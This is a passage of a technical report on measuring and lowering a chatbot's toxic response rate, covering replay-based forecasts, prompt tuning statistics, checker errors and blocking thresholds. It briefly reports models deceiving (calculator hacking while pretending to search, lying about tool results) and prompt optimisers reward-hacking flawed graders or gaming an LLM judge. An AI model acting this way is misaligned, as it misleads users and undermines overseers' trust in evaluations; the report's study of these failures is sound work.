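On hate and harassment, however, the hard prompts did slightly better. They predicted the direction correctly in all six cases, and simulation in five. Simulation's only miss was harassment under GPT-5.4, which rose by just 13%. These are the figures for both categories, per 100,000 responses:

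| | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 32.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Hate, GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The actual rates are also flagged rates, since the same grader produced them. Harassment and hate together made up about 0.10% of GPT-5.4's responses, the same toxic rate assumed for the running example.

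Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting its direction. A natural baseline is to forecast no change, which requires no work. Simulation was closer than this baseline for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. For harassment, one of those 9, simulation forecast a rate of 36.5, which was further from the actual 63.4 than the previous model's rate of 56.0.

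Williams and colleagues also turned the hard-prompt scores into rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(production rate) = α × log(hard-prompt failure rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into the formula. Simulation came closer than the formula to the actual rate in six of nine categories. Harassment was again an exception, as the formula gave 47.6. The formula is a line fitted to only three earlier models, and a developer without past production rates can't fit one.

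Simulation's advantage over hard prompts is less certain than it first appeared. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their hard-prompt estimates. Correcting it reduced the number of categories in which simulation did better from eight to six and raised the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if neither method were better) from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

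All three harassment forecasts were too low, by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. A consistent error like this is partly correctable. The developer simulates the old model too, and applies only the relative change to the old model's real rate:

forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

The simulated rate for hate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate of 17.8 by that ratio gives 31.2, which is closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 39.0 than the direct forecast of 25.1. The same calculation improves four of the table's six forecasts, leaves one almost unchanged and makes one slightly worse. The predicted changes in the GPT-5.6 card also come from comparing one simulation with another.

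### Where the errors came from

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5× across all the models and categories. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The worst forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was far larger and involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search the web. This behavior was first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

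Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and requests in that test are the same as in production, so any difference from the real rate must come from the replay itself. To isolate the effect of changes in what users ask, they then compared GPT-5.4's replayed rates on its own conversations with its replayed rates on GPT-5.2's conversations. The replay environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×.

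OpenAI suspects that the main fault was software that generated the replayed responses differently from the production system, and has since fixed it. In the GPT-5.6 card, the same check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of only 1.2×. Any developer with logs can run this check before trusting a forecast, by regenerating the logged responses with the current version of the application and comparing the flagged rates of the two sets. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the replay isn't realistic enough.

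Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A shopping assistant looks up prices and stock that will have changed by the time of the replay, and letting an untested version place real orders would be dangerous. For coding agents, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' replies. At first, when a judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model was given the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Toxicity probably depends less on tools than calculator hacking does, but an assistant that can't find an order during a replay may start an argument with the customer that never happened in production.

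Williams and colleagues found that a category's real rate often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of that weekly variation. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations because these are more likely to resemble the traffic after release.

A small developer will also have more sampling error, because it has fewer messages to replay. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In the running example, replaying 10,000 messages would produce only about 10 toxic responses, so sampling error alone could exceed OpenAI's median error.

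### Replaying public conversations

A developer who has no logs yet can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 between ChatGPT models and users who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the resulting rates with the models' rates in production.

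The old WildChat conversations gave more accurate forecasts than their age would suggest. Across three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent production data. Individual forecasts can be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of theirs were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

The largest errors were in six categories involving agents and tools, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat has little material of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Harassment and hate are not among the six categories. They are also easier for outsiders to study because a grader can judge them from the response alone, while some kinds of deception show up mainly in the model's private reasoning, which companies rarely release.

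For the developer of a shopping assistant, WildChat is more useful for choosing a model than for predicting a rate, because its users were talking to a general chatbot and few of them wanted help with things like returns. Even for choosing a model, the evidence is modest. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies validated WildChat only against ChatGPT's traffic. Once the assistant has a few weeks of its own messages, the developer should replay those instead.

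### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

In 2023, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published a rate of "non-conforming" language for its chatbot My AI. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023) reports the rate as 0.01%. Snap's *Early learnings from My AI and new safety enhancements* defines non-conforming language as any text that includes references to violence, sexually explicit terms, illicit drug use, bullying, hate speech and several other subjects. The most common case was My AI repeating inappropriate words from a user's question, which would not count as toxic under many policies.

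Google gave a much lower figure in May 2024 for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Google's *AI Overviews* puts content policy violations at fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. Here are the published figures side by side:

| Product | What counts | Out of | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, measured | Harassment | Responses | 63.4 |
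| GPT-5.5, forecast | Harassment | Conversation turns | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast | Harassment | Conversation turns | 8.6 |
| My AI | References to any of a long list of subjects | Not specified | 10 |
| AI Overviews | Any content policy violation | Unique queries | Under 0.015 |

The ranking is weak evidence of which product is safest. Snap's definition is far broader than harassment, so it should produce a higher rate, but its figure is less than a fifth of the forecast for GPT-5.5. Either My AI's conversations were much tamer or Snap's review caught a smaller share of the content that met its definition.

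Google's figure has a different kind of denominator. If "unique" means that each distinct query counts once, the figure ignores how many people saw each bad summary. The numerator may also be incomplete. Google mentions the figure while describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports, and a count based on those would miss violations that nobody reported. Reviewers would have to read about 21 million randomly sampled summaries and find no violations to support a limit of one in 7 million.

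The products also attract different requests. People ask a search engine for facts, but they ask a chatbot to play a villain or try to provoke it into swearing. Some of the figures were measured on a model without its safeguards, and others on the responses that reached users.

Running the same messages through every model and grading all the responses the same way removes most of these differences. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned responses. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking covers all kinds of misbehaviour, so a developer interested in toxicity would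 have to repeat the comparison with a toxicity policy.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some companies to publish error rates for their moderation tools, but not how often their chatbots give toxic responses. Under Article 15, online platforms and other intermediary services must report on their content moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal that a checker works in English but fails in Hungarian. Small companies are generally exempt.

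The Act defines content moderation as dealing with material that users of a service provide, so it is unclear how far the duty covers checks on a chatbot's own responses. An overall accuracy figure would not help readers much in any case, because it can exceed 99% even when most flags are false alarms.

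## Can prompts be tuned to lower the toxic rate?

A developer who finds the toxic rate too high can rewrite the generation prompt, which is cheaper than retraining the model. This often helps a little, but it is hard to tell whether a given rewrite has worked. Most of the flags in the running example are false alarms, so the prompt with the lowest flagged rate may just steer the assistant away from harmless subjects.

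### How much difference a prompt makes

Prompts written to reduce toxicity tend to be short and blunt. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) lists ten, one of which includes "You are always nice. Do not use negative words." A shopping assistant that followed this instruction would have trouble telling a customer that a refund was refused.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested what happens when the system prompt forbids toxic content. They used about 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that were likely to draw toxic text. The figures are average Perspective scores, not shares of toxic responses:

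| Type of model | Neutral prompt | Prompt forbidding toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.72% | 13.46% |
| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning | 31.37% | 20.89% |
| Reasoning, trained on written-out reasoning | 41.93% | 40.89% |

The instruction lowered the score by about a quarter for the ordinary models and by a third for those trained with reinforcement learning, but barely changed it for models trained on written-out reasoning. The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Ordinary traffic is much easier than these openings, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

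### The tuning loop

The developer draws a fixed set of real messages from the log, each with the conversation that led up to it, and splits the set in two. The model answers every message in the first part under the current prompt and under each candidate prompt, with the same settings each time. The developer runs the checker on all the responses, compares the share flagged under each prompt, and writes new candidates. Finally, the developer tests the best candidate and the current prompt on the second part, which was not used to choose that candidate.

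That last step matters because luck partly determines which of many candidates scores best. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on 10,000 messages each, and all 20 have a true toxic rate of 0.1%. Each prompt should produce about ten toxic responses, but there is a 75% chance that at least one will produce five or fewer. If that happens, the developer would think that this prompt had halved the toxic rate.

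Using the same messages for both prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. Some messages get toxic responses under almost any prompt, and with separate samples one prompt might get more of them. In a paired comparison, messages with the same verdict under both prompts don't affect the result. Suppose a new prompt prevents half of the assistant's toxic responses and causes no new ones. With perfect labels, a paired comparison needs about 16,000 messages to detect this, while separate samples need 47,000 for each prompt. Typically, about eight of the 16,000 messages would get a toxic response only under the old prompt. Even six would be statistically significant if no messages got one only under the new prompt.

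Pairing saves much less if toxic responses are mostly random. A model's word choice is usually partly random, so the two prompts may fail on different messages. Running the current prompt twice on the same messages and counting the verdicts that change shows how much of the variation is random.

### How many responses a comparison needs

For separate samples, the usual standard is a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of responses needed for each prompt is then about:

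7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the two prompts. With a checker, these are the flagged rates. The formula gives these sample sizes:

| Change in toxic rate | Perfect labels | Running example's checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 11,000 | 130,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 440,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.075% | 220,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 1,200 |

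A developer who relies on the checker needs more than nine times as many messages to detect a drop in the toxic rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, because the checker falsely flags about 0.5% of responses under either prompt, and the number of false alarms varies by chance. Testing both prompts on the same messages helps here too. If half of the false alarms occurred on the same messages under both prompts, the developer would need roughly half as many messages.

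Having people read the flagged responses and discard the false alarms takes much less work. This leaves the toxic responses that the checker caught, which make up 0.09% of responses under the old prompt and 0.045% under the new one. About 52,000 responses per prompt are then enough, and reviewers read only the 590 or so that the checker flags across both prompts. Reviewers should not know which prompt produced which response. This method relies on the checker catching the same share of toxic responses under both prompts, but tuning can change that share.

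### Enriched input sets

The last row of the table shows why developers tune prompts on enriched sets, which contain an unusually large share of messages likely to provoke toxic responses. For a shopping assistant, these might be complaints, insults and conversations that went wrong. If 5% of responses to such messages are toxic, a developer can detect a halving of that rate with about a thousand responses for each prompt being compared.

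The developer must also generate new responses under the current prompt as a baseline. If messages were chosen for the set because the assistant once answered them abusively, some of those answers happened by chance, and the same prompt would produce fewer abusive answers on a second run. Comparing a new prompt with the logged responses would therefore make almost any rewrite look successful.

Like OpenAI's hard prompts, an enriched set doesn't show the toxic rate in production. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran the RealToxicityPrompts test on their own model, again with 25 continuations per opening. At least one continuation was toxic for 87% of toxic openings and 44% of harmless ones. With no opening, the figure was 16%. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between toxic and harmless inputs in newer models.

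The relative improvement can also depend on the prompt. When Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's output, the toxic rate fell by about two-thirds for toxic prompts, to 31%, and by almost nine-tenths for harmless ones, to 5%.

A prompt can improve results on the enriched set while making production worse. Suppose 80 of the assistant's 200 daily toxic responses are replies to users who insult it, and the other 120 are sarcastic replies to ordinary complaints. If the enriched set contains only insults, a prompt that cuts toxic replies to insults from 80 to 40 appears to halve toxicity. If the same prompt raises the number of sarcastic replies from 120 to 180, the daily total rises to 220. A developer who knows how likely each message was to be selected can reweight the results, as with any score-weighted sample. Otherwise, the final test needs ordinary messages.

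### Letting a model write the prompts

Developers can also automate the search for a better prompt. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it picks one, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and shows the inputs, responses and scores to a second language model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA samples the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation task, so it doesn't keep revising a single prompt that did well early.

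This method works poorly when toxic responses are rare. A batch of 50 ordinary messages has a 5% chance of producing a toxic response but a 22% chance of triggering a false alarm from the running example's checker. Unless the developer used an enriched set, the optimiser would learn mainly from the checker's mistakes.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave the prompt optimiser GEPA three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the user asked for a chain of words and a list of possible faults in it, but the grader tended to mark down answers that admitted faults. Optimisation generally raised the flawed score and lowered a second score that measured what the researchers wanted.

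The optimised prompts usually described the exploit in plain language. When another model deleted those instructions, the flawed score fell and the intended one rose. Developers should therefore read an optimised prompt before using it and look for instructions such as "never discuss crime". None of the experiment's tasks involved toxicity, though, and exploits were easier to spot and remove than usual because most runs told the optimiser to look for them and the researchers told the editing model which one to remove.

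*SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) searches for settings that make a model's responses less harmful and more relevant. In the study, it chose among three system prompts and a range of sampling settings for a small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B. Harmfulness fell and relevance rose, but the most influential setting was one that encouraged the model to repeat itself. Repetitive text may really be safer, or the automatic scorers may simply rate it better. The study used no human judgements, so its results can't show which explanation is right. It also ran a separate search for each of only two user messages and reported the scores from those searches, without testing the chosen settings on new messages.

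### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2023) chooses prompts by a guaranteed upper limit on risk instead of the best average. The developer sets a maximum risk, α, and an acceptable chance of error, δ. The risk can be the average toxicity score or a measure of the worst responses. The method runs every candidate prompt on the same sample of messages and calculates an upper bound on each one's risk, allowing for the sample size and the number of candidates. It keeps the prompts whose bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these prompts have a risk of at most α. The developer can then pick the most helpful one.

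The researchers tested 20 prompts on 3,500 messages, using Flan-T5-XXL to generate responses and Detoxify to score their toxicity. They required at least 92.5% of responses to score no more than 0.05, with 95% confidence. On new messages, the most helpful prompt failed this requirement, while the one chosen by their method met it. The two prompts were worded so similarly that it would have been hard to guess which was safer. The first asked for accurate information, wisdom and friendliness, and the second for positivity, knowledge and kindness.

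The limit was very loose for a production assistant. It puts no cap on the scores of 7.5% of responses, or 15,000 a day in the running example. Checking that a prompt's toxic rate is below 0.1% takes far more data. With 20 candidates, a prompt would have to produce no toxic responses in about 6,000 to pass, and one with a true rate of 0.05% would do so only 5% of the time. To give that prompt an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 46,000 correctly labelled responses for each candidate.

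The guarantee also requires the sample to come from the same traffic as production. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for cases where it doesn't, but the developer needs unscored messages from the new traffic. They tested it on deliberately hostile messages, where the median toxicity score was 0.00083. The uncorrected bound of 0.00078 was too low. The corrected bound was valid, but at 0.015 it was nearly 19 times the true median.

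The guarantee covers the checker's scores, so it protects users only as far as those scores reflect toxicity. Sometimes no candidate passes, and the developer then needs a better model or better prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the judge's own prompt, limiting the share of attacks the judge misses while letting through as many harmless inputs as possible.

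### Tuning to the checker's mistakes

Removing every toxic response would lower the running example's flagged rate from 0.59% to 0.5%, but halving the false alarms would lower it to 0.34%. Choosing the prompt with the lowest flagged rate will therefore favour prompts that avoid topics and language that trigger false alarms, such as crime novels or slang. A prompt that halved the false alarms but doubled the toxic rate would still look like a clear improvement, because its flagged rate would be 0.43%.

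The same thing can happen with an LLM judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser working on a system that finds and explains defects. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to wrap every explanation in boilerplate containing those keywords. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

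The best-known evidence on toxicity is older and comes from stronger methods than prompting. Welbl and colleagues filtered a model's training data, filtered its output and steered its word choices. Average Perspective scores and average human ratings of sampled outputs both fell, so the methods worked. But after the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective to be non-toxic. Many of these false alarms simply mentioned an identity group.

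Some of this divergence would occur even if tuning didn't exploit the checker, because precision falls as toxic responses become rarer. In the running example, halving the toxic rate lowers precision from 15% to 8%. Further tuning to lower the flagged rate then depends more and more on avoiding false positives rather than toxic responses.

### When the comparison points the wrong way

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows how far a comparison can go wrong when the checker's error rates differ between the two versions. In this report's terms:

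change in flagged rate = J × change in toxic rate + change in sensitivity × new toxic rate + change in false positive rate × (1 − new toxic rate)

J, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is 0.895 under the old prompt. If the checker's error rates don't change, only the first term remains, and halving the toxic rate lowers the flagged rate by 0.045 percentage points. If the new prompt also raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.55%, the flagged rate rises slightly, so the new prompt looks worse even though it halves the toxic rate.

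In Schultzberg's example with common outcomes, a judge correctly identifies 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one. A real improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points.

In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) produced a similar reversal in simulations. They compared methods of scoring a model's confidence in its answers, using another model's predictions in place of correct labels. One method's true error was 0.0004 higher than the other's, but the biased predictions put it 0.0028 lower on average. Correcting the estimate with labelled examples, as in prediction-powered inference, brought the average difference back to 0.0004. The corrected estimate's spread was 20% smaller than with labels alone when the predictions were good, and 30% larger when they were misleading.

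### Checking the winning prompt

Human review of the flagged responses removes the bias from false alarms, but it can't show whether the checker has started missing a larger share of toxic responses. If a prompt replaces swearing with polite contempt that the checker misses, reviewers will see fewer toxic responses even though users receive as many as before.

A second checker can find some of these misses if the developer keeps it out of the tuning. For both prompts, people can read the responses that only the second checker flags. The two checkers should be different kinds of model, such as an encoder trained on online comments and an LLM judge given the written policy. Welbl and colleagues filtered output with a separate classifier so that Perspective would be an independent test, but both models were trained on online comments, and Perspective's flags on the most heavily filtered output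 were still mostly false alarms.

If two checkers like the one in the running example made independent errors, they would jointly flag only 0.0025% of harmless responses, and 97% of their joint flags would be correct. Real checkers often wrongly flag the same harmless responses, such as those containing slurs or crime stories, so the benefit will be smaller. Tuning a prompt against both checkers also means that neither can serve as an independent test of the result.

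People still need to label a random sample of responses, since both checkers may miss the same thing. The sample should exclude responses already used for tuning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Neither checker will flag an evasive answer. A prompt that makes the assistant apologise and end the conversation whenever a customer sounds angry could remove most toxicity, but it could also remove most of the help those customers need. d'Aloisio and colleagues found that two of the four small models they tested rarely gave harmful answers but often refused to answer. Across all four, less harmful responses tended to be less relevant to the question.

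Evasion is much easier to measure than toxicity because it is more common. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 correctly labelled responses for each prompt being compared. The developer should also measure helpfulness separately on complaints and other tense conversations, because a large drop in helpfulness there may barely change the overall average.

To decide whether to adopt a new prompt, a developer could adapt a betting-based rule proposed by Dey and colleagues to paired toxicity labels. A score starts at 1. For each message, the developer multiplies it by 1 + s if the new prompt removed a toxic response, by 1 − s if it caused one, and by 1 if nothing changed. The developer repeats this for five values of s between 0.05 and 0.9, averages the five scores, and adopts the prompt if the average reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the chance of that is at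 most 5%. Seven toxic responses removed and none caused would bring the average to 23. With ten candidate prompts, the average has to reach 200, which would take eleven removed and none caused. The researchers tested the rule on confidence scores, where it adopted a better candidate in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for an older method.

### Confirming the result on live traffic

An A/B test gives the new prompt to a random group of users and keeps the old one for the rest. With an even split, the assistant would produce 52,000 responses per prompt in about half a day, enough for the comparison in which people read the flagged responses. The test should run longer, because toxic responses cluster among a few users. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. They don't disclose the underlying rates, so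 a developer can't assume the same sensitivity for rare toxicity.

Labelling every experiment separately is expensive. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe the surrogate metric that Pinterest uses instead. The company divides posts into groups by classifier score and uses a labelled sample of all traffic to estimate what share of each group belongs to the category of interest. For any experiment, it then needs only the distribution of scores:

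estimated rate = sum over score groups of (share of traffic in the group × estimated rate within the group)

Pinterest uses this method for about 100 experiments a day, with labels from a language model. In one experiment, a single round of labelling found rates of 3.83% and 3.67%, too close to tell apart. The surrogate showed a relative reduction that was consistent from day to day and averaged 4.2%.

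The surrogate was less accurate when the experiment removed posts because of their scores. For two categories, it estimated reductions of 27.0% and 36.0%, while direct labelling gave 19.4% and 23.5%. Xu and colleagues consider the two methods consistent, but one of the surrogate's estimates, 0.87%, falls below the direct-labelling interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

A prompt tuned against a checker creates the same problem. The cruder checker from the sampling example gives high scores to 2,000 daily responses, 8% of them toxic, and low scores to the other 198,000, 0.02% of them toxic. If a new prompt moved 1,000 harmless responses from the high-scoring group to the low-scoring one, the surrogate estimate of the toxic rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.06%, although the actual rate would still be 0.1%. The developer therefore needs new labels for responses from both prompts before relying on the old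 calibration.

A team whose replays have predicted live results well may start adopting prompts without an A/B test. Schultzberg warns that the team then stops collecting the evidence it needs to tell when replays no longer predict live results, and recommends still live-testing a random share of the accepted changes.

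## How does blocking work, and where should the threshold go?

A model with a well-tuned prompt still produces some toxic responses, and a gate can stop the ones the checker flags. In the running example, the gate cuts the number of toxic responses that reach users from 200 a day to 20, but it also stops 999 harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the application does with a stopped response and how bad a toxic response is compared with a missing answer.

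### What happens to a flagged response

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. The assistant's response gives the correct delivery date, then mocks the customer for complaining. The checker flags the response. The application can then refuse to answer, send the response to a person, rewrite it or regenerate it.

Refusing means replacing the flagged response with a fixed message. It needs no further model call, and no toxic text can reach the customer after the flag. But the customer also doesn't get the useful parts of the response, such as the delivery date, and the application shows the same message for all 999 false alarms.

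A human reviewer could delete the insult and release the rest, and would recognise the false alarms. At half a minute each, the day's 1,179 flagged responses would take almost ten hours to read. The customer also has to wait for the review, which may be fine for email but not for live chat.

Rewriting means asking a language model to remove the abuse from a flagged response and keep the information. The application then has to check the result. If 20% of the 180 flagged toxic responses were still toxic after rewriting, a second check with 90% sensitivity would miss about four of those 36. The number of toxic responses reaching users would rise from 20 to about 24, but most customers whose responses were flagged by mistake would get an answer. The real number could be higher if the rewriter replaces open insults with polite contempt, which the checker is more likely to miss.

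Regenerating means discarding the response and asking the model for a new draft. This is easy to build. The checker also runs on each new draft, but every draft is another chance for a harmful response to get past it.

### Why retrying is not free

Take a message that gets a toxic draft half the time. The checker misses 10% of toxic drafts, so if the application writes one draft and refuses on a flag, the user receives toxic text 5% of the time. If the application keeps regenerating until a draft passes, the figure is about 9%:

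toxic share = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.995) = 0.05 / 0.5475 = 9.1%

The denominator is the share of drafts that pass the check. An application can also stop after a fixed number of drafts and refuse if none has passed:

| Drafts allowed | Toxic text delivered | Harmless answer delivered | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 49.8% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 82.4% | 9.3% |
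| No limit | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

In every row, 9.1% of the delivered responses are toxic. Retrying replaces refusals with more responses, but the toxic share stays the same. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes the general case, in which the output follows the model's original distribution, restricted to the texts that the guard accepts and rescaled to add up to 100%.

Retrying increases leaks more for messages that nearly always provoke abuse. If 90% of drafts are toxic, a toxic response gets through 9% of the time with one draft and 47% with unlimited retries. More toxic responses also get through when the checker is weak on a particular kind of abuse. If it catches only half of the toxic drafts for the original message, the leak rate is 25% with one draft and 33% with unlimited retries.

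The effect of retrying on the daily total depends on how concentrated the toxic responses are. If the 200 toxic responses came from 400 messages that each had a 50% chance of getting one, unlimited retrying would raise the number delivered from 20 to about 37. If every message had the same 0.1% chance, the number would hardly change. Toxic responses tend to cluster in a few conversations, so a developer should expect some increase.

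Retrying gets many harmless answers past the checker, because a false alarm caused by wording probably won't recur in the next draft. But the checker may flag every draft when the subject itself causes the false alarm, as with the plot of a crime novel, so the application still needs a limit on retries.

A better approach is to change something before the second draft, such as adding a stricter instruction. Suppose this lowers the chance of a toxic draft from 50% to 10%. With one such retry, and a refusal if the second draft is also blocked, the user gets toxic text about 5.5% of the time and a harmless answer 90% of the time. Unlimited retrying provides about as many harmless answers but lets through much more toxic text.

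### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A developer can derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a response is toxic, given its score. Delivering the response has an expected cost of p × the cost of a toxic response reaching a user. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a delivered toxic response)

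If a delivered toxic response is 50 times as bad as a false block, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is five times as bad, the cut-off is 1/6, or about 17%.

The running example's gate has a precision of about 15%, well above the 2% needed to break even at a ratio of 50 to 1 but below the 17% needed at 5 to 1. At 50 to 1, a day of blocking prevents as much harm as 9,000 false blocks would cause, and it produces 999 false blocks. At 5 to 1, it prevents only as much harm as 900 false blocks would cause and still produces 999, so the application would be better off without this gate. The gate breaks even at a ratio of about 5.6 to 1.

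But precision is an average over all flagged responses, and the cost rule applies to each score. Suppose the flagged responses fall into two groups. The last two columns give the net daily benefit of blocking each group, measured in false blocks:

| Score | Flagged | Toxic | Chance of being toxic | Benefit at 5 to 1 | Benefit at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 279 | 120 | 43% | 441 | 5,841 |
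| Just above the threshold | 900 | 60 | 7% | −540 | 2,160 |

At 5 to 1, the developer should raise the threshold and block only responses with very high scores, which turns a small loss into a gain. At 50 to 1, both groups are worth blocking, and the developer should consider lowering the threshold until the responses just above it have a 2% chance of being toxic.

The probabilities have to be calibrated on the application's own traffic. If the scores were calibrated on a half-toxic collection, as Perspective's were, the 2% cut-off would be a score of about 0.95 and the 17% cut-off about 0.995. A score of 0.5, the common default threshold, would mean a 0.1% chance that the response is toxic, the same as for a response picked at random.

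Costs also depend on what the application does with a flagged response. Suppose a delivered toxic response costs five times as much as a false block, and a human review costs a tenth as much as a false block. If reviewers make no mistakes, the application minimizes its expected cost by delivering responses when p is below 2%, refusing them when p is above 90%, and sending the rest to a reviewer. If it could only deliver or refuse, the cut-off would be 17%.

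Few teams can quantify the harm of an insult exactly, so an alternative is to cap false alarms and catch as much as possible under the cap. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* for a gate at the AI company Anthropic that targets dangerous misuse, such as help with chemical weapons, rather than toxicity. They tried combinations of thresholds for users' messages and the model's responses, and kept the one that detected the most misuse while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on real multi-turn conversations. They set looser limits on two other sets.

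*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) chose thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted combination of the false positive rate and the miss rate, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests. Weights for a toxicity gate need to account for how rare toxic responses are. The running example has 999 harmless responses for each toxic one, so weighting the two rates equally treats delivering a toxic response as 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. To treat it as 5 times as bad, the false positive rate needs about 200 times the weight of the miss rate.

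### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control sets a threshold so that the expected rate of some error stays below a chosen limit, α. It doesn't require calibrated scores or any particular score distribution. *CORA* (2026) applies it to software agents that operate a phone, allowing an action only if its risk score is low enough. A toxicity gate similarly delivers a response only if its toxicity score is low enough.

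The developer takes a random sample of n responses generated without blocking, has people label them, and runs the checker on them. The threshold is then the highest one for which:

(toxic responses in the sample that the gate would deliver + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The method works because, if the next response comes from the same source as the sample, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 responses that make up the sample and the next response. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next response is toxic and the gate delivers it.

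Suppose the assistant's developer wants at most 0.02% of all responses to be toxic and delivered, which is 40 a day. A sample of 20,000 responses contains about 20 toxic ones, and under the formula, the threshold can let through at most three of them. With a sample of 5,000, it must block every toxic response in the sample. With fewer than 4,999, no threshold qualifies, because the left-hand side exceeds α even if the gate delivers nothing.

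The limit on toxic responses has to be lower than the assistant's toxic response rate without blocking. *CORA* gives 1% as an example of a limit a user might choose, but the assistant would meet that without blocking anything, since only 0.1% of its responses are toxic.

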